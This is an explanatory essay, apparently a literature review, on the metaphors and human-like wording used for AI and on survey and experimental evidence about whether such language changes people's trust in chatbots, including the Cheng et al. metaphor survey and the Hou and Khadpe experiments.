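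This is an advantage over "hallucination", which suggests that a chatbot has two modes and that users might learn to notice when it switches. But the benchmark results count against the strongest version of the idea. A system with no sensitivity to the truth would be just as likely to answer when it was going to be wrong as when it was going to be right. When Gemini 4 Argon fails to get a question right, it gives a wrong answer only 4% of the time and otherwise declines or answers in part. Someone who holds Frankfurt's view can reply that the model has learned when not to answer but still has no concern for the truth. That could well be true, but users would still be wise to trust Argon's answers more than those of a model that never declines to answer.

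All three words draw attention to things that a chatbot made up. Many of the errors that Full Fact found were different, such as an outdated figure or a rule that applies in Wales but not in England. A user who checks only whether the facts and sources exist would miss all of these.

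## The metaphors people choose and how much they trust AI

Researchers and critics coined most of the metaphors that people argue about, but the public seldom repeats them. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected metaphors for AI from about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. People most often compared AI to a tool, a brain or a search engine. Comparisons to parrots were too rare to form their own category. Participants also rated their trust in AI, so we can see which metaphors go with more or less trust.

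### Twelve thousand answers, twenty metaphors

The researchers recruited roughly 1,000 people a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like … because …" with the best metaphor for how AI works. The researchers told participants that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking. Some participants might have asked a chatbot for an answer, so the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question 100 times and dropped 276 responses that closely resembled its replies. They kept 11,790 metaphors.

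The sample underrepresents older people and people without a bachelor's degree, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as nationally representative. In May 2023 only 2.7% of participants were 65 or older, and the share was mostly lower after that. About two thirds of the whole sample had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the national figure. The results therefore describe educated, working-age Americans better than the country as a whole.

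A program turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then found 50 groups of similar answers, which covered about 80% of the metaphors. The researchers merged these by hand into 20 groups. For example, they combined answers about stringing ideas together and answers about a chef combining ingredients into one group, "synthesizer". They then added leftover answers that were close enough to the average of a group. About a tenth of all answers still didn't belong to any group.

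Tools and brains were the most common metaphors (10% each), followed by search engines (9%) and assistants (8%). Friends made up 2% and gods 1%. People who choose the same kind of metaphor can still expect opposite things from AI. One participant compared it to "a genius friend who you can ask pretty much anything". Another described a knowledgeable friend who sometimes makes up details and so, unlike the first, has a reason to check the answers.

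### Scoring how human a metaphor sounds

Cheng and colleagues also measured how human each metaphor made AI sound. They used a method that *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) introduced for analysing research papers and news headlines. It relies on English pronouns, which are usually "he" or "she" for a person and "it" for a thing.

Take the sentence "AI is a teacher". The method removes "AI" and leaves a blank: "___ is a teacher". A small language model, trained to fill in missing words, computes how likely each word is to fit. Adding up the probabilities of the human pronouns gives P(human), and adding up those of the non-human pronouns gives P(non-human). The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

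A = ln(P(human) / P(non-human))

Suppose the human pronouns have a total probability of 0.60 and the non-human ones 0.10. The ratio is 6, so A is about 1.8. For "AI is a library", the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.50, so A would be about −3.2. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. When A is 0, human and non-human pronouns are equally likely, and when A is 1, the human ones are about 2.7 times as likely. In the metaphor survey, every answer with A above 0 counted as human-like.

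To check the method, two of its developers marked 400 sentences by hand without seeing the scores. The sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. But the score reflects how a sentence is worded, which can differ from what its writer believes. For example, a sentence saying that large language models "don't actually think" scores high because thinking is something people do, even though the sentence denies that the models do it.

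To score metaphors for warmth and competence, the researchers used lists of 6,180 words that earlier work had linked to being warm or cold, able or unable. They subtracted the average embedding of the cold words from that of the warm words to get a direction from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that direction, from −1 (cold) to 1 (warm). They scored competence the same way.

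Scores for single answers can be odd. For example, "shoddy thief" scored as warm and a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave scored as cold. Averages over hundreds of answers should be more dependable. On average, every group of metaphors scored positive for both warmth and competence except "thief", which was slightly positive for competence but negative for warmth. Metaphors that sounded more human also tended to sound warmer, though the correlation across individual answers was weak (r = 0.17), and they sounded very slightly less competent (r = −0.07).

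### More human and warmer, but less competent

Over the survey period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. The metaphors "friend", "teacher", "assistant", "child", "robot" and "god" became more common, while "search engine", "computer", "mirror" and "synthesizer" became less common. The fall in competence scores is surprising because the models were improving quickly. It may be partly because the metaphors that became less common, especially "computer" and "search engine", had some of the highest competence scores.

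Because the scores can start close to zero, a 41% rise may reflect only a small change in how people write. Each trend is also based on about a dozen monthly averages. That is enough to establish the steep decline of "computer" (r = −0.92), but the rise of "assistant" (r = 0.60) is less certain. Different people answered each month, so the data don't show whether any individual switched from "search engine" to "friend".

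Changes in the sample could explain a little of the trend. White participants made up 74% of the sample in May 2023 and 61% in April 2024, and participants of colour gave more human-like metaphors throughout. But the difference between the groups would have to be very large to produce most of a 34% rise.

### What predicts trust

Participants rated three statements about trust from 1 to 5: that AI will produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe and secure to use. Cheng and colleagues combined the ratings into one trust score and tried to predict it with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same. They added the factors in three steps.

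The researchers first predicted trust using only the date, each person's gender, race and age, and how much the person used AI tools. These explained 12% of the variance in trust, meaning that the squared error of the predictions was about 12% smaller than if the researchers had guessed the average score for everyone. Adding the metaphor groups raised the figure by 3 points, and then adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it by another 6, to 21%. For willingness to adopt AI, the same steps raised the variance explained from 10% to 18%.

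The metaphor groups were entered first, so any information they share with the warmth scores is attributed to the groups. The 6 points are therefore what the scores add beyond the groups. The scores can add something because they are based on the whole answer, including the part after "because".

That is also a reason for caution. Someone who writes that AI is like a wise old friend because it "can give very helpful advice" has already expressed some trust in it. The warmth of the answer may predict this person's trust well, but that doesn't mean the warmth caused the trust.

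The table shows results for 14 of the 20 groups. The last column gives the difference in trust, in points on the five-point scale, after controlling for the other variables in the regression. "None" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Trend | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear trend | None |
| Brain | 10% | No clear trend | +0.15 |
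| Search engine | 9% | Falling | −0.10 |
| Assistant | 8% | Rising | None |
| Robot | 8% | Rising | None |
| Computer | 7% | Falling | None |
| Genie | 4% | No clear trend | None |
| Mirror | 4% | Falling | −0.17 |
| Child | 4% | Rising | −0.17 |
| Synthesizer | 3% | Falling | −0.22 |
| Teacher | 3% | Rising | None |
| Friend | 2% | Rising | None |
| God | 1% | Rising | +0.16 |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear trend | −0.60 |

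"Thief" stands out, although only 57 people chose it. Many of them were complaining about plagiarism or lost jobs. Someone with that complaint may well believe that AI's output is accurate but deny that AI has a positive effect on most people. The trust score combines these two judgments, so a low score in this group doesn't necessarily mean that its members doubt a chatbot's answers.

When Cheng and colleagues used only the metaphor groups to predict trust, "friend", "teacher" and "assistant" were all associated with higher trust. These associations disappeared once the model included warmth and competence, which suggests that people who chose these metaphors trusted AI more because, or at least to the extent that, they described it as warm and competent. Human-likeness mattered much less. Going from the lowest score to the highest was associated with 0.24 more points of trust for human-likeness,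 compared with 1.26 for warmth and 1.23 for competence.

### Why the survey can't show that people trust AI too much

The results fit several explanations. A metaphor might raise or lower trust, or people might pick a metaphor that suits the trust they already have. Experience could also shape both trust and the choice of metaphor. Catching a chatbot inventing a source, for example, may lead someone both to trust it less and to compare it to a child. Use of AI tools was the strongest single predictor of trust, with a difference of 1.54 points between the lightest and heaviest users. Using the tools might build trust, or people who trust them might use them more.

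The researchers acknowledge that the order of the questions is also a problem, because participants wrote their metaphor before they rated their trust. Writing "AI is like a thief" may lead someone to rate AI more harshly than they otherwise would. To find out whether a metaphor has an effect, researchers have to assign it at random, as in the experiment on machines, tools and companions in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025).

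Cheng and colleagues warn that metaphors such as "friend" and "assistant" may lead to unwarranted trust and over-reliance, and they suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". Their data provide little evidence on either point. Nobody in the survey had to decide whether to accept a chatbot's answer, so we can't tell what share of right or wrong answers people would have accepted. Someone who compares AI to a god might believe everything it produces, or might use it only for tasks it does well, in which case high trust would be sensible. People who chose "tool" also trusted AI about as much as people who chose "genie", other things being equal.

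The question was also about "AI" in general, which includes chatbots. But a participant could have been thinking of image generators, factory robots or the Terminator, all of which appear in the answers.

### Which groups choose which metaphors

People who describe AI in more human-like terms don't always trust it more. Women and non-binary people used more human-like metaphors than men did, but trusted AI 0.22 points less in the regression. They chose "robot" and "genie" more often, while men more often chose "teacher", "search engine" and "computer". Their metaphors also implied less warmth and competence on average.

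Participants of colour gave metaphors that were more human-like, warmer and more competent than those of white participants, and they also trusted AI more, by 0.13 points. Black participants in particular reported more trust. "Genie" and "god" were more common among participants of colour, and "search engine" was more common among white participants. In the breakdown by race and gender, though, "search engine" is among the top three metaphors listed for Black men and Black women as well as for white men.

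Participants aged 38 and over also trusted AI more than younger ones, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had found the reverse. The older participants chose "friend" more often, and their metaphors described AI as more human-like but less competent. Younger people more often chose "search engine", "genie", "mirror", "animal" and "child". Few participants were over 65, so the older group was mostly middle-aged people who do paid online studies and may be more at ease with technology than others their age.

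Cheng and colleagues infer that women, older people and people of colour face a higher risk of over-reliance, because these groups use more human-like metaphors. For women, this is hard to reconcile with their lower trust in AI. It could be true of the other groups, but the survey didn't measure reliance.

*Framing Generative Artificial Intelligence through metaphors* (Iannella, Sansone and Bortolotti, 2026), a smaller survey, asked 296 Italian university students for a metaphor for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. It compared the answers by gender, generation, field of study, type of university, training and awareness of the technology, and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. With 296 people spread over six categories, however, the survey could easily have missed differences as modest as the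 American ones.

### Students and teachers

The Italian students, whose average age was 36, answered between March and August 2024. Objects were the most common type of metaphor (27%), followed by people (22%) and sacred or mythical beings (13%). One student compared generative AI to the oracle of Delphi, and another to Nutella, "nice and sweet, as long as you don't overdo it". About 44% of the metaphors contained no judgement of the technology, while 22% were balanced, 19% negative and 16% positive.

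Other groups have given quite different proportions. Iannella and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 281 Chinese students of English, in which half the metaphors were human and 29% were tools or machines. The contrast with Italy might be due to national culture, or to the task, since the Chinese students were describing help with learning a language, which usually comes from a person.

The wording of a question can change which metaphors people choose, even within one small group. Iannella and colleagues also describe work by An and colleagues (2024) with 21 American students. The students mostly named tools, above all Google, when asked what ChatGPT is, but more often described a friend, an assistant or a conversation partner when asked how it interacts with people. Cheng and colleagues asked Americans how AI "works", and might have collected more metaphors about friends and fewer about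 search engines if they had asked what AI is like to talk to.

For *High heels, compass, spider-man, or drug?*, Jin, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 277 international postgraduates in the United Kingdom what AI was like in their academic writing. Most described something that did more than correct or polish a text. Scientific American's *Is ChatGPT a Drug?* lists more of the answers, including a bridge, a mind reader and a personal shopper. One student compared using AI to wearing high heels, because it made the writing look elegant "although I occasionally fall flat on my face". A researcher who recorded high heels only as an object would miss that warning. All the students already used GPT-4, which then required a paid subscription, so the study left out people who had tried AI and given up on it.

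Technical training doesn't stop people from comparing AI to humans. For *It's like "X"*, Gerhardt, Shiekh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 57 engineering instructors at seven American universities in spring 2025 and asked them for a metaphor or analogy for generative AI. Among the answers that implied what kind of thing AI is, 54% described a social being and 44% a technical object. Among those that implied a relationship with AI, 64% described a partner, 32% a tool and 4% a threat.

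These figures depend on some debatable coding. The researchers counted "stochastic parrots" as a social being because a parrot is an animal, although people who use the phrase usually mean that the system understands nothing. The links between instructors' answers are more informative. Instructors who described a technical object also tended to describe something that imitates understanding, matches patterns and has serious limits. Those who described a social being tended to credit it with real understanding and abilities close to a human's. One of them still saw a reason to check its work, comparing it to an intern who can be innovative but doesn't know the workplace, "so you need to keep an eye on that".

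People can also think of AI in two ways at once. *Generative Confidants* (2026) describes people who turned to AI for emotional support and felt as if they were chatting with a friend, while knowing it was an information-processing system. Some also called it objective and unbiased. A survey that allows one metaphor per person would record either the friend or the machine, so it couldn't show whether each gives the person a different reason for trust.

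### Have the trends continued?

There seems to be no later round of the American survey, so it is unclear whether metaphors have kept getting warmer and more human since August 2024. The instructors interviewed in 2025 often used human comparisons, but there is no earlier group to compare them with, so we can't infer a trend from their answers. Researchers' language continued in the same direction for a few more months. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applied a yes-or-no version of AnthroScore to research abstracts and found human-like wording in 34% of them in January 2023 and 40% in December 2024.

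Polls on attitudes to AI are more recent, but they show different trends. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the worldwide share who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. If Americans' metaphors follow their attitudes, some of the warmth that Cheng and colleagues recorded may have faded. But a person may think AI is bad for society and still describe their own chatbot as a friend.

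## Human-like language in news and public explanations

People who compare AI to a friend or a brain have usually read about it as well as used it, and some of that writing describes software as if it were a person. News stories report what a chatbot "thinks", companies advertise models that "reason", and researchers write that a model "struggles" with a task. Critics believe this wording leads readers to overrate AI and trust it too much. Whether they are right depends on how common the wording is and whether it changes what readers believe.

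### How often the news describes AI as a person

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular free news sites in the United States, Britain and India, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The articles came from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, and contained 49,120 sentences about AI.

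A program labelled the role of each person or thing in a sentence. In "artists warn against AI images", for example, the artists are the speaker and the images are part of the topic. The researchers listed roles that normally belong to people, mainly thinking and speaking, and counted the sentences in which AI had one of them, such as "the AI wrote".

Such sentences were rare, with 190 before the launch (3.22% of sentences about AI) and 1,011 after it (2.33%). The number rose fivefold even though the share fell, because the sites went from an average of 132 articles about AI a month to 842. An ordinary news reader would therefore have met human-like wording far more often than before.

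Most of the fall is explained by stories about what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age, many of which appeared in the summer of 2022 after new image generators came out. Two annotators put 42 and 48 of the 190 earlier sentences in this group, compared with 11 and 17 of 200 sampled later ones. Without these stories, the shares would be roughly 2.5% and 2.2%, a gap that could be due to chance. The wording that grew most after the launch was about communication, such as "AI said" and "we asked AI".

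These figures are probably too low, because the method skips sentences that refer to AI only as "it" and ignores human names for AI products. The two annotators agreed on only 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. One, a computer scientist, tended to see ordinary technical terms where the other, a social scientist, saw human qualities. This disagreement supports Freire and colleagues' view that anthropomorphism in AI is mainly an act of interpretation. Ordinary readers probably differ just as much over whether "the AI learns" implies that the AI has a mind.

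These articles most often presented AI as an instrument that somebody used. The program found this role 2,709 times and the role of helper 522 times, which fits the popularity of "tool" in the American metaphor survey. Only three of ChatGPT's ten most frequent roles were also among the most frequent for AI in general. Most of the others involved communication, such as receiving a request.

A larger change after the launch was in what the articles were about. The share that mentioned some kind of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The annotators also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences (35% according to one annotator and 31% according to the other) and about two thirds of the later ones (64% and 67.5%).

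More colourful metaphors exist, but the studies that collect them can't show how common they are. Esbrí-Blasco (2024), in *Metaphorical conceptualization of AI in digital discourse*, analysed blog posts that presented AI as a slave, a partner or an alien invader, and excluded generic metaphors such as "AI is a tool". Raza and Meghji (2025), in *Anthropomorphizing AI*, labelled the titles and descriptions of 1,141 of 1,782 YouTube videos as human-like, but had found the videos by searching for phrases such as "chatgpt thinks". Even so, they judged only 59 of the videos to be strongly anthropomorphic.

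### Research papers, headlines and company blogs

Journalists get some of their wording from researchers. When Cheng and colleagues introduced AnthroScore, the pronoun-based measure described earlier, they used it to score 601,964 abstracts in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and 55,185 in computational linguistics. They also scored the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited the computer science and statistics papers.

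The language in research abstracts became more human-like over the years in both collections (r = 0.54 and r = 0.63), and papers on language models scored higher than other papers. Headlines scored higher than abstracts in each of the ten largest research fields, but showed no significant rise over time. The method could score only about 3,000 sentences from headlines, compared with about 950,000 from the larger set of abstracts, so it could easily have missed a modest trend in headlines.

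A text's score can be high relative to other texts but still low in absolute terms. The average in a random sample of sentences was −3.28, meaning that the scoring model gave "it" and similar pronouns about 27 times the probability of "he" or "she". The verbs that distinguished the most human-like headlines were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool". Some of these are hard to avoid. A journalist who writes that a program beat the best human players is reporting a result, and most readers will understand it that way.

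*Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) gives a much higher figure for research. Of the first 100 abstracts from a leading computational linguistics conference in 2022, 81 dealt with language models, and 32 of those (40%) used human-like terms. The paper's examples include models that "solve" or "address" a problem, wording that many readers wouldn't notice. An abstract also needs only one such phrase to count, so the 40% isn't comparable with the 2% or 3% of news sentences.

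Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender (2026) examined texts including company blogs, news and scientific writing, and sorted human-like wording into eight kinds, which Glessmer (2026) summarises in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*. Writers may present a system as a thinker ("learning"), or give it the products of thought ("skills"), emotions ("struggling"), speech ("explaining"), actions ("helping"), a human job ("tutor"), a name or a body ("consuming" data). The classification helps readers spot such wording, but it doesn't show which kinds companies use most.

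Both news counts end in 2023. Chatbots have since begun to carry out long tasks with little supervision, so journalists may now have better reason to describe them with action verbs, and may do so more often.

### Why critics want plainer words

Criticism of human-like language for software is older than chatbots. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 against "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be proved. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and then trying to convince someone that it understands anything.

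Bender and Inie fear that human-like words hide a system's limits and encourage people to rely on it too much. They also think such words shift attention away from the people who build and use it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* makes the same point about companies. Saying that a system "decided" something makes it less clear who is responsible than saying that a company configured, tested and released a model with known faults.

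Inie, Zukerman and Bender therefore recommend rewording. In Glessmer's examples, "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT", a chatbot is "good for" a task instead of "good at" it, and "artificial intelligence" becomes "probabilistic automation". The first change makes it clearer who acted. But the same rule can hide what a system did when it chose its own steps. "Piper used Claude to fix a game" is true, but it leaves out that Claude found the screenshot of the error and worked out the cause.

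Cheng and colleagues want researchers to use less human-like wording, but they acknowledge that it can make technology easier to understand for people with little technical knowledge.

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* lists many user studies that link seeing AI as human-like with trust, reliance and the sharing of sensitive information. But that perception may come from a system's name, voice or manner of speaking, which its designers control. A reporter's choice of verb is a much weaker cue. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind of cue "anthropomorphization by design" and the second "anthropomorphization by description", and tests the second.

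### Do people prefer a product that "thinks"?

Inie and colleagues invented 16 products and arranged them in eight pairs, such as two drones or two sources of legal advice. They wrote two short pitches for each product, one human-like and one plain. Each of the 954 participants saw every pair, with the human-like pitch for one product, picked at random, and the plain pitch for the other. Some chose the product they would trust more for their own use, some chose the one they thought would give its users better output, and some did both.

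In choices about personal trust, people did not pick products with human-like pitches significantly more often than products with plain ones. They picked the human-like version 2,544 times (51.0%) and the plain version 2,441 times. The result for better output was almost identical, at 2,529 to 2,439.

This is fairly precise evidence against a large average effect. If we treat the choices as independent, the 95% confidence interval for personal trust runs from about 49.6% to 52.4%. At the top of that range, human-like wording would change only a few choices in a hundred.

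The average hides some differences between products. People preferred the human-like pitches for recommendation systems and personal assistants (p = .004 for each, in the combined data on personal trust). They preferred the plain pitches for drones in the first of two rounds. Of two competing legal products, one did better with a human-like pitch and the other with a plain one.

In the second round, Inie and colleagues paired each kind of human-like wording with different products. Wording about thinking had seemed to help in the first round, when it described the recommendation systems and personal assistants, but the advantage disappeared when it described tutoring and shopping products. The product therefore seems to have mattered more than the kind of wording. Age was the only personal characteristic linked to the choices, mostly because people aged 61 to 65 favoured the human-like pitches.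 With so many subgroups, that link could easily be due to chance.

Participants' comments help explain why the wording made so little difference. Many distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less damage. For example, one participant comparing a lorry with a bus would "trust AI more to transport goods than people".

The design also limits what the result can show. Participants had to choose the product they trusted more, which doesn't measure how much they trusted either one. The products kept their names in both versions, so even the plain pitch for the legal adviser "Judy" included a human name. None of the products existed, so the study could not test whether people would act on their advice.

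### The same articles in two wordings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is a newer experiment that used longer and more realistic texts. The researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science between January and May 2026. They surveyed each person before and after the person read seven or eight pages taken from three published articles. They dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people.

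The researchers edited explanatory articles about large language models and recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. The sources included a feature from MIT Technology Review and an OpenAI press release. For each technology, one group read a human-like version and another read a plain version with the same content. For example, readers of the human-like version read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the plain version read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI.

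The surveys produced 13 measures. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible they were for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also gave their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how well testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society.

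To estimate the effect of the wording, Hou and colleagues compared how far each group's average had moved:

effect = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

On the five-point question about AI's effect on society (higher is more positive), the average among people who read the human-like articles about language models rose from 2.20 to 2.33, while the average among those who read the plain ones rose from 1.84 to 1.97. Both rose by 0.13, so the estimated effect of the wording is zero. Comparing only the scores after reading would have been misleading, because the groups were just as far apart beforehand.

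The researchers judged the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here the hypotheses were that the wording has no effect and that it has some effect. A factor of 8 in favour of no effect means the results were eight times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has some.

Hou and colleagues treat a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong evidence. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, with factors from 3.8 to 9.2. The evidence was inconclusive (1.8) on the remaining measure, whether AI will equal human teachers. The table shows the average changes on three of the measures.

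| Text | AI's effect on society (higher is better) | Faith in safety testing | Worry about losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Bayes factor for no effect of wording | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.1 |

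The study included articles about danger to check that reading could change people's views within a single session, and it did. Readers became more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confident in safety testing (37). There was moderate evidence that readers did not change their views on the responsibility of users and developers or, overall, on AI replacing people. Results on the other measures were inconclusive.

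This check is less rigorous than the main comparison, because Hou and colleagues looked only at the change within one group. For safety testing and loss of control, they also asked different questions before and after. The later questions about control were more extreme (for example, that humans may become unable to turn AI off), which probably explains why agreement fell in every group. Agreement fell least among people who had read about danger, so those articles may have increased worry without the test detecting it.

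The table also contains a fairer test of whether content matters, although the paper doesn't discuss it. Worry about losing control fell by 0.35 points on average among people who read about language models and by 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. That difference of 0.37 is much too large to be due to chance, whereas human-like wording made a difference of only 0.03. Because people were assigned to topics at random and answered the same questions, the difference between topics must come from the articles. One of the articles on language models explained that nobody knows exactly how they work.

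Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, to see whether they would pick up the human-like wording. The evidence suggested that they did not, and it was strong for the articles on language models. However, people who had read about danger used more human-like phrases afterwards. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor they report, 2.7, is below their own threshold for moderate evidence.

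### How small an effect could the experiment have missed?

The results for language models alone, which matter most for chatbots, are weaker than the combined results. The evidence favoured no effect on seven of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on five. On the last measure, about teachers, it slightly favoured an effect (1.6).

A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. Hou and colleagues assumed that any effect would typically be about half a point on the five-point scales. When they assumed a quarter of a point instead, as a check, only two of the 13 measures for language models still gave moderate evidence of no effect. The experiment therefore provides better evidence against a half-point effect than against a quarter-point one.

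Earlier research on metaphor suggests we should expect a small effect at most, perhaps about the d = 0.11 that Brugman and colleagues found for political metaphors. Hou and colleagues compared 366 readers of articles that used human-like language with 352 readers of plain ones. With groups of that size, a real effect of 0.11 would be statistically significant only about three times in ten.

Hou and colleagues suggest that such effects could build up as people repeatedly encounter the same wording. That is plausible, but the effects could also fade as readers stop noticing phrases like "the AI said", just as people no longer think of a computer's memory as the human kind. Most participants had used chatbots before and had presumably read plenty about them in human terms. A few plain articles could hardly undo that, so the experiment cannot show what people would believe if they had never encountered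 human-like wording.

Even a tiny shift could matter for public opinion if it affected millions of people, but it would matter much less to one person deciding whether to believe a chatbot's answer about a medicine.

### Labels, minds and answers

Both versions of the language-model articles still used the human-like terms "AI" and "deep learning", so the experiment did not test these labels. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with more competence than terms such as "decision support systems" or "machine learning". A label may influence people more than a verb does because it identifies the kind of thing they are dealing with, and they may see it before they know anything else about the product.

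Labels that praise a product seem to have less effect. In a 2025 experiment by John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy, cited by Hou and colleagues, describing the AI in cars as "trustworthy" or "reliable" had no overall effect on people's judgements. Readers may dismiss such words as advertising.

Critics could also object that Hou and colleagues asked about the wrong beliefs. The phrase "the model thinks" would most directly affect whether people believe that the model thinks, and none of the 13 measures covered that. Someone might become more convinced that chatbots understand language without changing their views on doctors' jobs or safety testing. Beliefs about chatbots' minds do seem open to influence, since short videos that presented chatbots as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them. However, those videos made the comparison openly, while the edited articles only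 implied it through word choice.

Inie and colleagues measured stated trust and Hou and colleagues measured opinions about AI, but neither study gave people a chatbot's answer to accept, reject or check. Wording could conceivably affect that decision without changing the opinions people report in a survey. But it is hard to see how it would help them tell right answers from wrong ones, and so know which to check, because a phrase like "the model outputs an answer" applies equally to both.

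## Expectations set before the first conversation

News articles mostly describe AI in general, but the introduction on a chatbot's own page describes the product someone is about to use, so it can raise or lower their expectations of the conversation. Two psychological theories make opposite predictions about what happens when the conversation turns out better or worse than expected.

### Assimilation and contrast

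Assimilation theory holds that people see roughly what they expect to see, so someone who expects a brilliant chatbot will tend to overlook its mistakes and rate it highly. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people rated an interactive system higher after reading a good review of it and lower after reading a bad one.

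According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by comparing it with what they expected, so users should be more satisfied with a chatbot that is introduced modestly. Users of Amazon's Alexa, for example, sometimes discovered its hidden jokes, overestimated its abilities as a result, and were then disappointed.

A simple formula makes the difference clearer. Let Q be the rating that the experience alone would earn, E the rating a person expects to give, and R the rating the person gives in the end:

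R = Q + b(E − Q)

A positive b means assimilation, where the rating moves towards what the person expected, and a negative b means contrast, where it moves away. Suppose the experience is worth 4 out of 5. With b = 0.25, someone who expected 2 rates it 3.5 and someone who expected 5 rates it 4.25. With b = −0.25, the same two people rate it 4.5 and 3.75.

In both cases, the person who expected 2 ends up with a higher opinion than before, and the person who expected 5 ends up with a lower one. Researchers therefore can't tell the theories apart by checking whether opinions rose or fell during use. They have to compare the final ratings of people who started with different expectations.

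### A toddler, a teenager, an executive and a professional

Khadpe and colleagues did this two years before ChatGPT. They chose their metaphors with the stereotype content model, a psychological theory in which people judge one another mainly on warmth (good nature, sincerity) and competence (intelligence, skill). Fifty people rated each candidate metaphor on both, from 1 to 5. The researchers then picked one metaphor for each combination of high and low:

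- a toddler (competence 1.54, warmth 3.36)
- an inexperienced teenager (competence 2.25, warmth 2.65)
- a shrewd travel executive (competence 3.40, warmth 2.22)
- a trained professional travel assistant (competence 4.05, warmth 3.62)

The main experiment had 140 participants. Most read that the bot they were about to use was "modeled after" one of these four characters, while a comparison group read no metaphor. Everyone then used text chat to plan a holiday from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris, choosing a hotel and round-trip flights.

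Khadpe and colleagues hired five customer-support workers to secretly play the bot. The workers searched a database of hotels and flights, kept their replies neutral and said so if the database lacked an answer. They didn't know which metaphor each participant had read. The researchers wanted a bot that performed as well as a human, so that their results would still apply as AI improved. They excluded 13 participants who suspected the bot was a person.

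The table compares the two low-competence metaphors (toddler and teenager) with the two high-competence ones. All scores run from 1 to 5, and the last row comes from a separate group who only read a description.

| Measure | Low-competence metaphors | High-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
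| Desire to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |
| Willingness to try it, without a chat | 1.50 | 2.95 |

People who expected less of the bot liked it more afterwards, as contrast theory predicts. The gap in intention to adopt is about 0.7 standard deviations, many times the average effect that Brugman and colleagues found for political metaphors. With only 56 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller. But a large effect is more plausible here than for political metaphors, because participants had probably never heard of the bot and read the metaphor just before using it.

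People who had read a warm metaphor were more willing to cooperate with the bot than those who had read a cold one (4.23 vs. 3.85). They also used more words per conversation (101 vs. 82) and chatted for about four minutes longer. Warmth had no significant effect on their intention to adopt the bot.

Khadpe and colleagues see partial support for assimilation in these results, but the warm metaphors didn't make the bot seem much warmer after the chat. Before the chat, people expected a warmth of 3.53 if they had seen a warm metaphor and 2.71 if they had seen a cold one. Afterwards the ratings were 3.64 and 3.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The metaphor seems to have affected how people treated the bot more than how they saw it afterwards.

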